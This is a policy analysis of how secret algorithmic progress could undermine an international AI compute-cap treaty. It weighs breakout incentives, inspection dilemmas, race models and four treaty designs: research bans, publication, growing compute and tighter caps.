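Suppose two states have equally good algorithms and both train at the cap, so each has an effective compute of 1. The treaty is meant to keep the best model at that level. One state then secretly triples its algorithmic efficiency.

| What the inventor does | New cap, as a share of the old | Inventor's effective compute | Rival's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
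| Says nothing | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Reports the gain but keeps the method | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Publishes the method | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The inventor does best by saying nothing.

A state that cared only about its rank might still report the gain, since it would stay three times ahead. But the rival would learn from the report that a better method exists and is worth looking for. It would also resent having its effective compute cut to a third because of something another state had done. It would probably ask for proof of the gain, and the most convincing proof is the method itself.

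Honest delegations would struggle too, because they have no agreed figure for yearly efficiency gains. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. A delegation that wanted to hide a breakthrough could argue for the lowest estimate and support it with respectable research.

Asking for a lower cap could also look suspicious. A state with good algorithms and few chips gains on a rival with many chips as the cap falls, so its call for a cut might mean that it has a secret method, or just that it is afraid of AI. Suppose the rival first puts the chance of a hidden efficiency lead at 10%. If states with such a lead call for cuts half the time and other states a quarter of the time, the call should raise the rival's estimate to 18%. But a state with a secret method might want a high cap, so that it can use the method in larger runs. If such states call for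 cuts only a tenth of the time, the same call should lower the estimate to 4%.

A government that already distrusts its rival can therefore find a bad motive whether the rival supports or opposes lowering the cap. It can take support as a sign that the rival no longer needs much compute, and opposition as a sign that the rival is benefiting from a secret gain in algorithmic efficiency.

### What a hidden lead would be worth if the treaty failed

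Suppose one state has a hidden tenfold lead, with an effective compute of 10 to its rival's 1. If the treaty then collapses and both can use 100 times the capped compute, those figures rise to 1,000 and 100. The lead is still tenfold, but if a decisive military advantage takes an effective compute of 500, the leader can now get it with its next large training run, while the rival needs a further fivefold gain. At the twelvefold yearly growth of recent years, that would take the rival about eight months.

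The leader might not need long to break the cap. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, 100,000 H100s would finish a training run 100 times the legal size in about 12 days, once engineers had prepared it.

The result also depends on which state has the lead, because their stocks of chips may differ greatly. The table below uses the sevenfold American lead over China in compute and gives all figures relative to the old capped level.

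| State with a hidden tenfold lead | Leader and rival under the cap | Leader and rival after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two states with equal chips | 10 and 1 | 1,000 and 100 |
| China | 10 and 1 | 1,000 and 700 |
| United States | 10 and 1 | 7,000 and 100 |

If China had the better algorithms, a collapse of the treaty would cut its advantage from tenfold to 1.4-fold, so it would have good reason to preserve the treaty. If the United States had them, a collapse would increase its advantage from tenfold to seventyfold. On these figures, China has more to fear from a breakout than the United States does, even though American debate is mostly about Chinese cheating.

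Fear of a breakout could cause one. At twelvefold growth a year, a tenfold lead equals about 11 months of growth. A government that believed it was that far behind could make up the difference by restarting large training runs 11 months before its rival did. It might do so even if its rival had no hidden lead.

### Would the stored-up progress arrive all at once?

This arithmetic assumes that both states can use 100 times as much compute as soon as the treaty ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an older post from a research group that studies the future of AI, examines that assumption. It defines "overhang" as the extent to which developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. According to the post, a cap leads to a sudden jump in capability only if the cap ends abruptly or developers evade it, and only if progress can then largely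 catch up with where it would have been without the cap.

AI Impacts compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress catches up completely, while in the other it resumes at its old rate, so a three-year pause leaves AI three years behind for good. AI Impacts thinks the truth is "somewhere in the middle" but doesn't estimate where.

The choice greatly affects a hidden lead. If training compute resumed its old growth of fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase would take 3.3 years, giving the rival time to find or steal the better method. If compute jumped by half of the catch-up on a logarithmic scale, it would rise tenfold, and the two states would have 100 and 10 instead of 1,000 and 100.

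Developers might not catch up completely after a pause, partly because they would have had less practice with large training runs. They learn from each one, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better if the same developer did one of 10²⁷ the year before. AI progress also brings revenue, recruits, useful data and tools that speed up research, and developers would have missed some of these during the pause.

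A signatory with a secret method would also know only how well it worked under the cap. If the method's benefit grew with compute as quickly as the transformer's did, a tenfold lead at the cap would become about 36-fold in a run 100 times larger. But some methods help less as models grow, so the lead might shrink instead. The leader could be nearly as uncertain as its rival about how a breakout would turn out, which might make a cautious government hesitate.

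AI Impacts also doubts that a cap would produce much extra algorithmic progress to store up. It thinks it implausible that laboratories would switch from larger runs to better algorithms, because researchers don't move so easily between the two kinds of work and laboratories are not short of money for algorithms. It also argues that if laboratories could easily have made faster progress on algorithms, they would presumably have been doing so already. This objection is fair for companies, which were its subject, but weaker for a government that can hire new people and had little interest in algorithms before the cap.

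The treaty might also end gradually, with a government lifting the cap in steps or letting it expire on a known date. But AI Impacts lists a "Sputnik moment", named after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, among the possible causes of a sudden reversal. Discovering that a rival had been hiding much better algorithms would be that kind of shock.

### Progress that nobody can hand back

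In *The Closing Window*, Barnett rates how hard it would be to reverse fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He puts continued algorithmic progress among the five that are almost impossible to reverse. Moving chips into hidden facilities would be easier to reverse, though a government would need strong political support to do so.

If inspectors find an undeclared data centre, the owner can hand over the chips or destroy them in front of witnesses, and the other parties are roughly as safe as before. A state caught with a secret algorithm can't give it up in the same way, because its researchers still know how it works. The state could remove its lead by sharing the method with everyone, but then the parties would have to lower the cap for all of them.

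Even a sincere change of policy would be hard to prove. If a new government closed its predecessor's covert project and dismissed the staff, its rivals would still have to assume that it could use the results. Barnett describes a similar problem with trained models. Developers keep many copies during training, and the largest downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, so a state can't prove that it has deleted them all. A training method can take up far less space.

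Algorithmic progress would be irreversible even if every signatory obeyed the treaty. If a cap collapsed after ten years in which algorithms had legally kept improving, states would have the old chips or better ones, along with ten years of new methods. Barnett therefore thinks that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### What an inspector would learn

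States often refuse the closer inspections that might ease their distrust. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a model in which one state may secretly arm while another watches for cheating. The two can make a deal without inspections if the watching state can see enough from outside, with satellites or spies. Otherwise, the other state has to let it in for a deal to work.

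Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, the state that might arm will keep to the deal if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance that the state would lose, G is what it gains by arming compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

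For example, let λ be 5%, S be 20, G be 100 and k be 1. Monitoring then has to catch an attempt at least 16% of the time. If the prospect of a breakout triples G to 300, the minimum rises to 68%. If G stays at 100 but researchers become twice as likely to succeed, the minimum is 39%. A large stock of idle chips makes a secret method worth more if the treaty fails, so algorithms need closer monitoring.

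Signatories would need more assurance about one another's algorithms than Coe and Vaynman's analysis suggests, because Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns at once when an attempt to arm succeeds. A state that found a better algorithm could keep it secret while still benefiting from the treaty.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could agree to enough inspection to deter it. Real inspections also reveal other things, such as where a base is weakest, that can help the inspecting state in a war or an arms race. A deal is therefore possible only if some level of inspection deters cheating without giving away too much.

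Coe and Vaynman cite Iraq as one case that supports this argument. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections, because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of exposing their weaknesses, while France wanted them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did limit the building of large warships, which spies could check without inspections.

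Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and don't look like anything civilian. They make a similar comparison between producing nuclear material and building a bomb from it. The plants that produce the material are big, slow and few. Building the bomb is a smaller job that a state can do quickly at many military bases and disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Checking a ban on bomb-building would therefore take far more intrusive inspections.

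A few people can do algorithmic research with ordinary equipment, and it looks much like legal work to make permitted models cheaper. An inspector would have to read code and talk to researchers to have much chance of finding a violation.

An inspector who reads training code can also learn every method in it, including the legal ones, whereas counting missiles doesn't show an inspector how to build a better one. An honest state with the best algorithms would therefore lose its lead by proving that it was honest. A state with worse algorithms would have less to lose and might gain new methods by inspecting others.

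The harm from this is limited, because a rival that copies a method catches up but does not get ahead. Two states with almost equally good algorithms could therefore open their code to each other fairly safely. But a state with a large lead, which the others most need to inspect, has the most reason to refuse. The AI reviewer that Scher proposes, which would report only violations, could ease this problem if both sides trusted it.

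Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer when civilian firms with no role in national security run the sites. Private companies now do most frontier AI research, though some also work with armed forces. If a hidden race led governments to move this research into military laboratories, inspectors would see intelligence work and weapons projects along with the algorithms. Barnett expects states that keep inspectors out of military data centres to keep them out of classified AI programmes too. Their exclusion would be a problem even if no such programmes existed, because other states would still need to check.

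The two superpowers did overcome this kind of reluctance. Barnett points out that they accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, despite deep distrust. Coe and Vaynman find that Cold War negotiators agreed to inspections in the rare cases where they judged the risk to their secrets fairly mild, as in the later talks on intermediate-range missiles. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make arms control possible.

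### Is it safer to know how far a rival has got?

Even if inspectors could reveal each side's progress, that knowledge might make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a simple model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can move ahead by taking fewer precautions. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

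A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When skill decides the race, a team gains little by cutting corners.

With two teams, the winner's level of safety depends on what the teams know, up to a maximum of 1:

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Safety is μ/(2e).
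- **Each team knows only its own capability, c.** Safety is c/(1 + e), so weak teams gamble.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** Safety is the winner's lead in capability divided by e. The leader takes only as many precautions as it can afford without making it worthwhile for its rival to gamble.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the chance of a disaster:

| Enmity, e | Highest capability, μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
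|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A race is safest when no state knows its own capabilities or its rivals', but states with working AI programmes could hardly return to that ignorance. In a hidden race, each state would know its own algorithms and have to guess at its rival's. Full disclosure would then raise the risk of disaster from 33% to 42% for bitter enemies in a race decided largely by skill, but lower it from 56% to 42% for less hostile states in a race where cutting corners matters more. Halving the enmity reduces the risk whether or not the states know each other's capabilities.

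Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Their model is seriously limited for judging a treaty because its teams always race and choose only how carefully. Governments in a treaty also have to decide whether to race at all, and they may need information about each other to decide against it.

The model also gives the whole prize to the team with the highest score, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for races in which a small lead doesn't guarantee victory. They model states developing a dangerous military technology, where an accident would harm every state but precautions slow a state down. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Revealing rivals' capabilities can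 raise or lower the risk, because states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close have more reason to skimp on precautions.

Full disclosure could be more dangerous under a compute cap, because a cap brings the leading states closer together. Without a cap, China might learn that it was far behind and see little point in taking risks to catch up. With equal compute, the gap would depend only on algorithms, so disclosure would be more likely to show a close race. The danger would be greatest if the treaty collapsed soon after inspectors had shown both sides that they were nearly level.

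Being behind may also change how much risk a state takes. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or only moderately hostile state that trails the leader doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up, whereas a very hostile state close behind may take the risk sooner. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led people to take more risks. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate reward and moved a player ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if that player won or tied.

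The experiment is only a rough guide to how governments would behave, because its setbacks harmed only the player who took the risk, while an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. But it suggests that a government that wrongly believes it is behind may act as recklessly as one that is, which makes unfounded suspicion dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It also predicts that racing will increase secrecy, which would give officials less reliable information about whether they were behind.

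### How much could a covert project achieve?

The most reassuring estimates come from the AI Futures Project. In one branch of its Plan A scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 as much compute as open research. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners expect the two governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips and calculate that a state using the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

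A rough check gives a similar answer. If quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, a covert project with 200 times less compute than open research would take about 14 years to do what open research does in one. The match between the two figures is only weak support for them, because both assume that compute largely determines the speed of research.

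The size of the covert project is also uncertain. The planners estimate that a well-run Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Their middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the number in the scenario. These figures don't account for the chance that someone would find the chips later.

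If the covert project got half of the progress it needed from leaked algorithms, the wait in the rough calculation would fall from 14 years to seven. This risk is one of the planners' main reasons for letting compute grow while holding back algorithms, since other people's methods can spread to a hidden laboratory and their chips can't.

Leaks seem likely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which people played out an AI race. Theft of trained models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in every game, and the victims often discovered it only near the end, when it could undo everything they had achieved. A covert project might also rediscover forbidden methods independently, especially if it started with experienced researchers.

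A tightening cap would make these problems worse than in Plan A because it takes the opposite approach to compute and algorithms. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete the largest legal training run in about half an hour, and a run a thousand times larger in a little over three weeks. Other states might still have more chips for small experiments, but none could legally train a model of that size. A hidden stock of chips that would barely matter alongside enormous legal data centres could therefore be decisive if legal training runs were small.

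The planners say they remain substantially uncertain about covert projects and that members of their team had different intuitions. They are very confident that no covert project would exist by 2040 in their scenario, because of better technology such as lie detectors and AI verification that protects private information. Without that technology, they still think investigators would very likely detect a project of 500,000 chips, but they are less sure. They would worry much more if the deal began after AI systems had already started to speed up AI research dramatically.

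The reassurance would weaken anyway as algorithms improved. If a dangerous model takes 500,000 chips to train today, 100 chips could train it in the same time after about 8 years of threefold yearly gains in efficiency, or after 21 years at 1.5-fold. Astral Codex Ten concludes that deals that don't rely on trust become impossible once university-sized hardware is enough to train such a model, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. It also notes that the START treaties survived for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

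## Could the treaty's terms remove the hidden race?

A state has reason to do secret algorithmic research under a cap because a better method gives it a lead that its rivals can't see and can't legally match with more chips. Drafters could try to remove that reason by banning the research or making everyone publish it. They could also let compute grow, so that a better algorithm matters less, or set the cap so low that researchers can't run the experiments they need. Scher and colleagues propose combining a research ban with a low cap, while the AI Futures Project proposes combining publication with growing compute.

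### Banning the research

Article VIII of the agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop it
- ways to train a model across scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or to get around the compute limits
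- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which they would prevent. Scientists could still develop AI for specific purposes, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as their work didn't make AI more capable in general.

Article VIII of the draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts any improvement to frontier-model methods that would make AI more capable, or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts training methods designed for consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It contains no exemption for specific applications.

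The difference in wording matters because most progress comes in small steps. A method that makes training 20% more efficient is hardly dramatic, so it might be legal under the agreement by Scher and colleagues. But six such methods together make training three times as efficient, which is an ordinary year's progress. The wording in *If Anyone Builds It* covers these small steps, but it could also apply to a company that changes its training methods only to make a chatbot cheaper to run.

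Researchers can't always tell where a project will lead, so Scher and colleagues would have each country set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. The reports would go to the treaty's technical body, which must share all its information with both the United States and China. An honest report would therefore give neither country a lead, but a government that wanted a lead would not report the discovery.

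Scher informally estimates that a ban would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He expects investors to withdraw and most people to obey the law, partly because they fear prison. He calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. The table shows what this drop would mean for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP if efficiency would otherwise triple each year.

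| Research effort left | Yearly gain if progress is proportional to effort | Cap needed after ten years | Yearly gain if progress depends on the square root of effort | Cap needed after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3x | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 3x | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10% | 1.12x | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.42x | 3.1 × 10²² |
| 1% | 1.01x | 9 × 10²³ | 1.12x | 3.3 × 10²³ |

Without a ban, the cap would have to halve every 7.6 months. If a ban reduced the effort to a tenth, the cap would have to halve only every two to six years. A ban that worked this well would largely solve the problem of the cap falling into the range of ordinary computers.

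It would do less to stop a hidden race between states. Scher's reasons apply mainly to companies and individuals who fear the law, but a government running a covert project can protect its researchers from punishment. If there are 20,000 relevant researchers in the world, 1% of their effort equals the work of 200 people, which is close to the few hundred whom Scher and colleagues consider critical to frontier AI today.

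A ban also makes a secret advance more valuable, because states that obey it stop improving their algorithms. If one state improves its algorithms 1.4-fold a year while the others comply, it will be more than five times ahead after five years. As long as the treaty lasts, though, that state can safely use the new methods only on hidden chips.

The agreement would also restrict free inquiry by forbidding people to teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to prevent superintelligence. American courts have not settled whether the government may impose such restrictions. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

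Scher and colleagues offer two other precedents that are closer to AI. Until 1996, the United States used its weapons export rules to keep private companies from widely developing and using cryptography. Like an AI algorithm, cryptography is mathematics that people can write as code. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do some especially dangerous DNA experiments. Asilomar suggests that scientists may accept limits when they share the fear behind them, but those limits covered certain experiments, not the main work of an industry.

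Scher warns that governments could use some of a ban's enforcement tools to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be the greater danger to freedom, since it might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That is a good reason to prefer the ban to an open race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a looser treaty that would also prevent superintelligence.

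Under the ban, states rich in researchers would lose the legal use of their main asset, and China would lose its legal route to overtaking the United States. States with ample computing power could keep running existing models, so they would find the ban easier to accept than a deep cut in hardware. But both drafts also restrict progress in chipmaking, which could put off Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose cooperation the treaty needs.

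### Publishing the research

Plan A would instead let the public see nearly all frontier AI research and training, a policy its planners call "total research transparency". Companies would do all of this work in special research data centres, and separate data centres would run approved models for customers. Companies would still own the machines, but American and Chinese auditors would make sure the companies logged everything they did.

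The logs would go into two databases. One would hold the trained models, some training data and a few other secrets, and nobody could read it directly. The other would hold everything else, including the code, the instructions given to AI systems and the systems' written reasoning. Anyone could request information from it, and whatever left the site would also go into a free public database. Anyone could buy computing time at the site and run experiments with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

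The planners would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second to keep people from stealing the models. At that rate, sending out a training program of 50,000 lines, or about two megabytes, would take two seconds. Sending a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days even if it used the whole connection, and copies of everything sent would appear in public. The limit would therefore protect models much better than algorithms.

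A published method gives its inventor no lasting lead, because rivals can use it too. The planners illustrate this with "neuralese", a design in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of text that people can read. Many researchers think neuralese would make models harder to supervise, but each company has a reason to explore it in case a competitor does. If all research were public, a company would see any serious attempt by a competitor and could copy the result, so it would have much less reason to explore neuralese first.

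Publication would also make it easier to manage a cap that tightens over time, although the planners don't propose one. Everyone could test the best public method, so the parties could lower the cap by the right amount without relying on a rival's claims.

Some of the incentive would remain, because the inventor would still have a short head start and researchers often publish for reasons other than profit, as Google's researchers did with the transformer. A state that cheated could use everything its rivals published and add its own secret discoveries.

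The planners considered two less open versions. In "filtered transparency", researchers work inside a guarded site but can go home, and auditors write reports that the governments may redact before releasing them. In "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors stay at the site and can't send information out, so everyone else has to trust the auditors. The planners made very rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak from each version. The last two columns of the table treat these guesses as shares of progress on a logarithmic scale, and the slower rate of legal progress is only an example.

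| Version | Share of progress that leaks | Covert project's gain after five years if legal progress is 3x a year | Gain if legal progress is 1.2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 40x | 1.8x |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 13x | 1.5x |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 2.2x | 1.1x |

Even full publication would not reveal everything, because some progress comes from large datasets that would stay in the secret database. The planners say they aren't security experts, and they don't say how quickly the leaks would happen.

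In this example, slowing research protects against covert projects better than hiding it does. A covert project gains more from the few leaks out of a sealed site where progress is fast (2.2x) than from slow progress that is fully published (1.8x). The planners also rely mainly on keeping people from developing new algorithms, because they think it would be extremely difficult to protect algorithms from foreign governments.

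Critics of Plan A reply that publication would give any discoveries to covert projects and countries outside the treaty. Some expect someone to eventually find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If researchers published it, tens of thousands of people might be able to use it, and nobody could take it back. These critics would punish researchers for sharing such ideas and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories.

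One of the plan's defenders answers that under this arrangement the American and Chinese governments would both know the algorithm, and either could use it without the other finding out. The deal would then survive only if both feared the technology enough to hold back voluntarily. The critics' rule would still protect better than publication against smaller states and private groups, because it would keep the algorithm from them, at least for a time. But publication protects better against a hidden lead between the two main signatories.

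The planners chose publication mainly because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If only AI companies understand the latest systems, governments have to rely on advice from the companies they are trying to regulate. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by an employee of the AI evaluation non-profit METR, also says openness would help. METR currently has to explain in advance why it needs to publish each piece of information, and companies can remove material from its reports. If research were public, anyone could see whether a company was following the rules.

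According to the same blog post, these terms would wipe out the companies' extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. The planners expect leading companies and much of the American government to object. China and smaller states with good researchers would gain more, because they could learn the leaders' methods and buy time on the leaders' machines. In return, they would give up any advantage from their own discoveries.

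### Letting compute grow instead

Plan A also lets supervised compute grow while restricting new algorithms, the reverse of a compute cap. This makes a secret algorithm less valuable over time. In the scenario, compute grows a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, or about 4.6-fold a year. A covert project with a fixed stock of chips would have to make its algorithms about 4.6 times as efficient every year to avoid falling further behind. Legal growth would match a secret threefold gain in less than nine months, whereas under a fixed cap the gain would keep its full value for as long as it stayed secret. Compute grows more slowly from 2033 to 2040, so matching the same gain would take about 20 months.

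In a post on open questions about the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, one of the planners also hopes to encourage advances that depend on scale, which would help large legal projects but not small hidden ones. The planners have not yet worked out how to do this.

Somebody would still have to decide which algorithms to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think the research is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. After the two presidents argue and threaten each other, China agrees to a ban. In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic objects that countries sign treaties so that they don't have to settle each dispute with threats. The planners reply that they considered adding more rules, and that handling disputes case by case would still be better than the current situation.

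The growing stock of chips creates a bigger problem if the deal fails. Forethought estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems make AI research ever faster, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, progress that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the same progress would take less than a day. The AI Futures Project now puts the factor at six instead of five, with an 80% chance that it lies between 3.5 and 8. With a factor in that range, a collapse in 2033 would make the explosion 12 to 64 times as fast.

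Growing compute therefore weakens the incentive for secret research while the treaty lasts, because a better algorithm matters less every year. But a government that expects the treaty to fail has more reason every year to keep a better algorithm ready, since it could use it on far more chips.

Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the planners answer this danger partly with "mutually assured compute destruction". Each government could destroy the other's data centres but would expect to lose its own in return. The critic in the exchange with the AI Futures Project doubts that this would work as well as nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to tell them that an AI project had become dangerous. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips might also use the threat to gain an advantage.

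In an AI Futures Project post, one of the planners acknowledges that limiting compute instead of algorithms would avoid much of the danger from a large stock of chips and be easier to enforce. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on whether governments fear a hidden project more than a sudden collapse.

Growth by compute would appeal most to states that own or make many chips, because their investments would keep their value. It also promises economic benefits to everyone. In the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, economic growth would roughly double every year despite the slowdown. States with many researchers and few chips would get less out of their talent, although they could buy time in the research data centres.

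It is less clear that China would want the deal. The critic puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and points out that China leads in many other industries, including batteries, robots and electricity. The planners answer that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal, because a country that is falling behind generally has more to gain from one.

Ordinary users would lose some privacy, because governments would monitor what went in and out of approved data centres to make sure the chips there ran only permitted models. The critic says only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run AI services with a full guarantee that nobody kept users' data, and those could run only less capable models. The planners say their plan would still work with far more private use.

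### Lowering the cap further

The parties could instead keep a compute cap and lower it faster than measured efficiency rises, to leave a margin for methods that nobody has reported. The table starts from a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and compares an honest state, whose algorithms improve threefold a year, with a state whose algorithms secretly improve sixfold a year. Both start with an effective compute of 1.

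| Yearly cut in the cap | Cap after three years | Honest state's effective compute | Cheating state's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²² | 1 | 8 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 0.13 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 10²¹ | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The margin helps prevent a catastrophe. If the parties cut the cap sixfold each year, even the cheating state gets no further than the level they originally accepted. But the cheating state is still eight times ahead of the honest one in every row, so a government that cares about its rank has the same reason to cheat as before. The honest state also has to give up most of the capability the treaty was meant to leave it.

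A lower cap could do more to curb secret research if it also restricted experiments, which would require the parties to limit research hardware as well as the size of training runs. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If ordinary research slowed by the same factor, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would fall to 1.2-fold. The project hasn't settled how much progress would slow if governments limited only the largest experiments. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, so a limit on experiment size would have to be very low to stop most of the work.

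Such a limit also falls unevenly, because honest laboratories would lose their chips while a covert project kept its own.

Governments could allow some ordinary uses of AI. Scher and colleagues explain that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore require data centres that serve customers to use slow cables, which would let them run models but make training impractical. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken this safeguard, which is one reason to restrict research on them even if the treaty leaves other algorithms alone.

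The rules wouldn't cover consumer devices at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 costs $40,000, so a cheaper phone or laptop can't contain one. Combining hundreds of smaller chips to match an H100 would also be very inefficient. But these arguments depend on a limit of at least several H100s. If the parties cut the cap tenfold a year and kept the original margin against small clusters, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to 0.016 after three years. The rules would then cover gaming computers and university laboratories that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

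Inspectors would be overwhelmed well before that. The agreement by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, unless the treaty's governing council agrees to change the limit. If a state spread its secret experiments over a hundred buildings, inspectors would need five years to visit them all, even if they had the addresses. The council must also approve every inspection by consensus. The United States and China are its first members, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

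A more drastic option is to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a state might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needs for superintelligence, which would give others time to intervene. They decided against this because they think governments can track existing chips and people can put them to good use. One Plan A author thinks the option might be as good as his own plan but worries that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more in a world with few legal ones.

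A very low cap would deter compute-rich states most, because they would lose both their lead and much of their investment. Talent-rich states would draw level with them in compute, but their researchers could run fewer experiments. If researchers and compute are strong complements, talent-rich states would lose much of the benefit.

The table compares the four designs, each taken on its own.

| Design | Effect on secret research | Verifiability | Appeal to talent-rich states | Appeal to compute-rich states |
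|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ban | Stops most commercial work but makes a state's secret advance more valuable | Poor for small teams | Low, because they lose the legal use of their main asset | Mixed, because they keep existing models but can't improve them |
| Publication of nearly all research | Removes the lead from legal discoveries but supplies covert projects | Good at declared sites, poor elsewhere | Fairly high, because they can use the leaders' methods | Low for a state that also leads in algorithms, higher for one that doesn't |
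| Growing compute, restricted algorithms | Makes a secret method less valuable unless the treaty collapses | Good for large stocks of chips, harder for new algorithms | Fairly low, because research counts for less | High, because chips keep their value |
| Very low or fast-falling cap | Slows legal research but leaves the relative lead from a secret method intact | Worse with every cut | Mixed, because they draw level but have fewer experiments | Very low, because they lose their main advantage |
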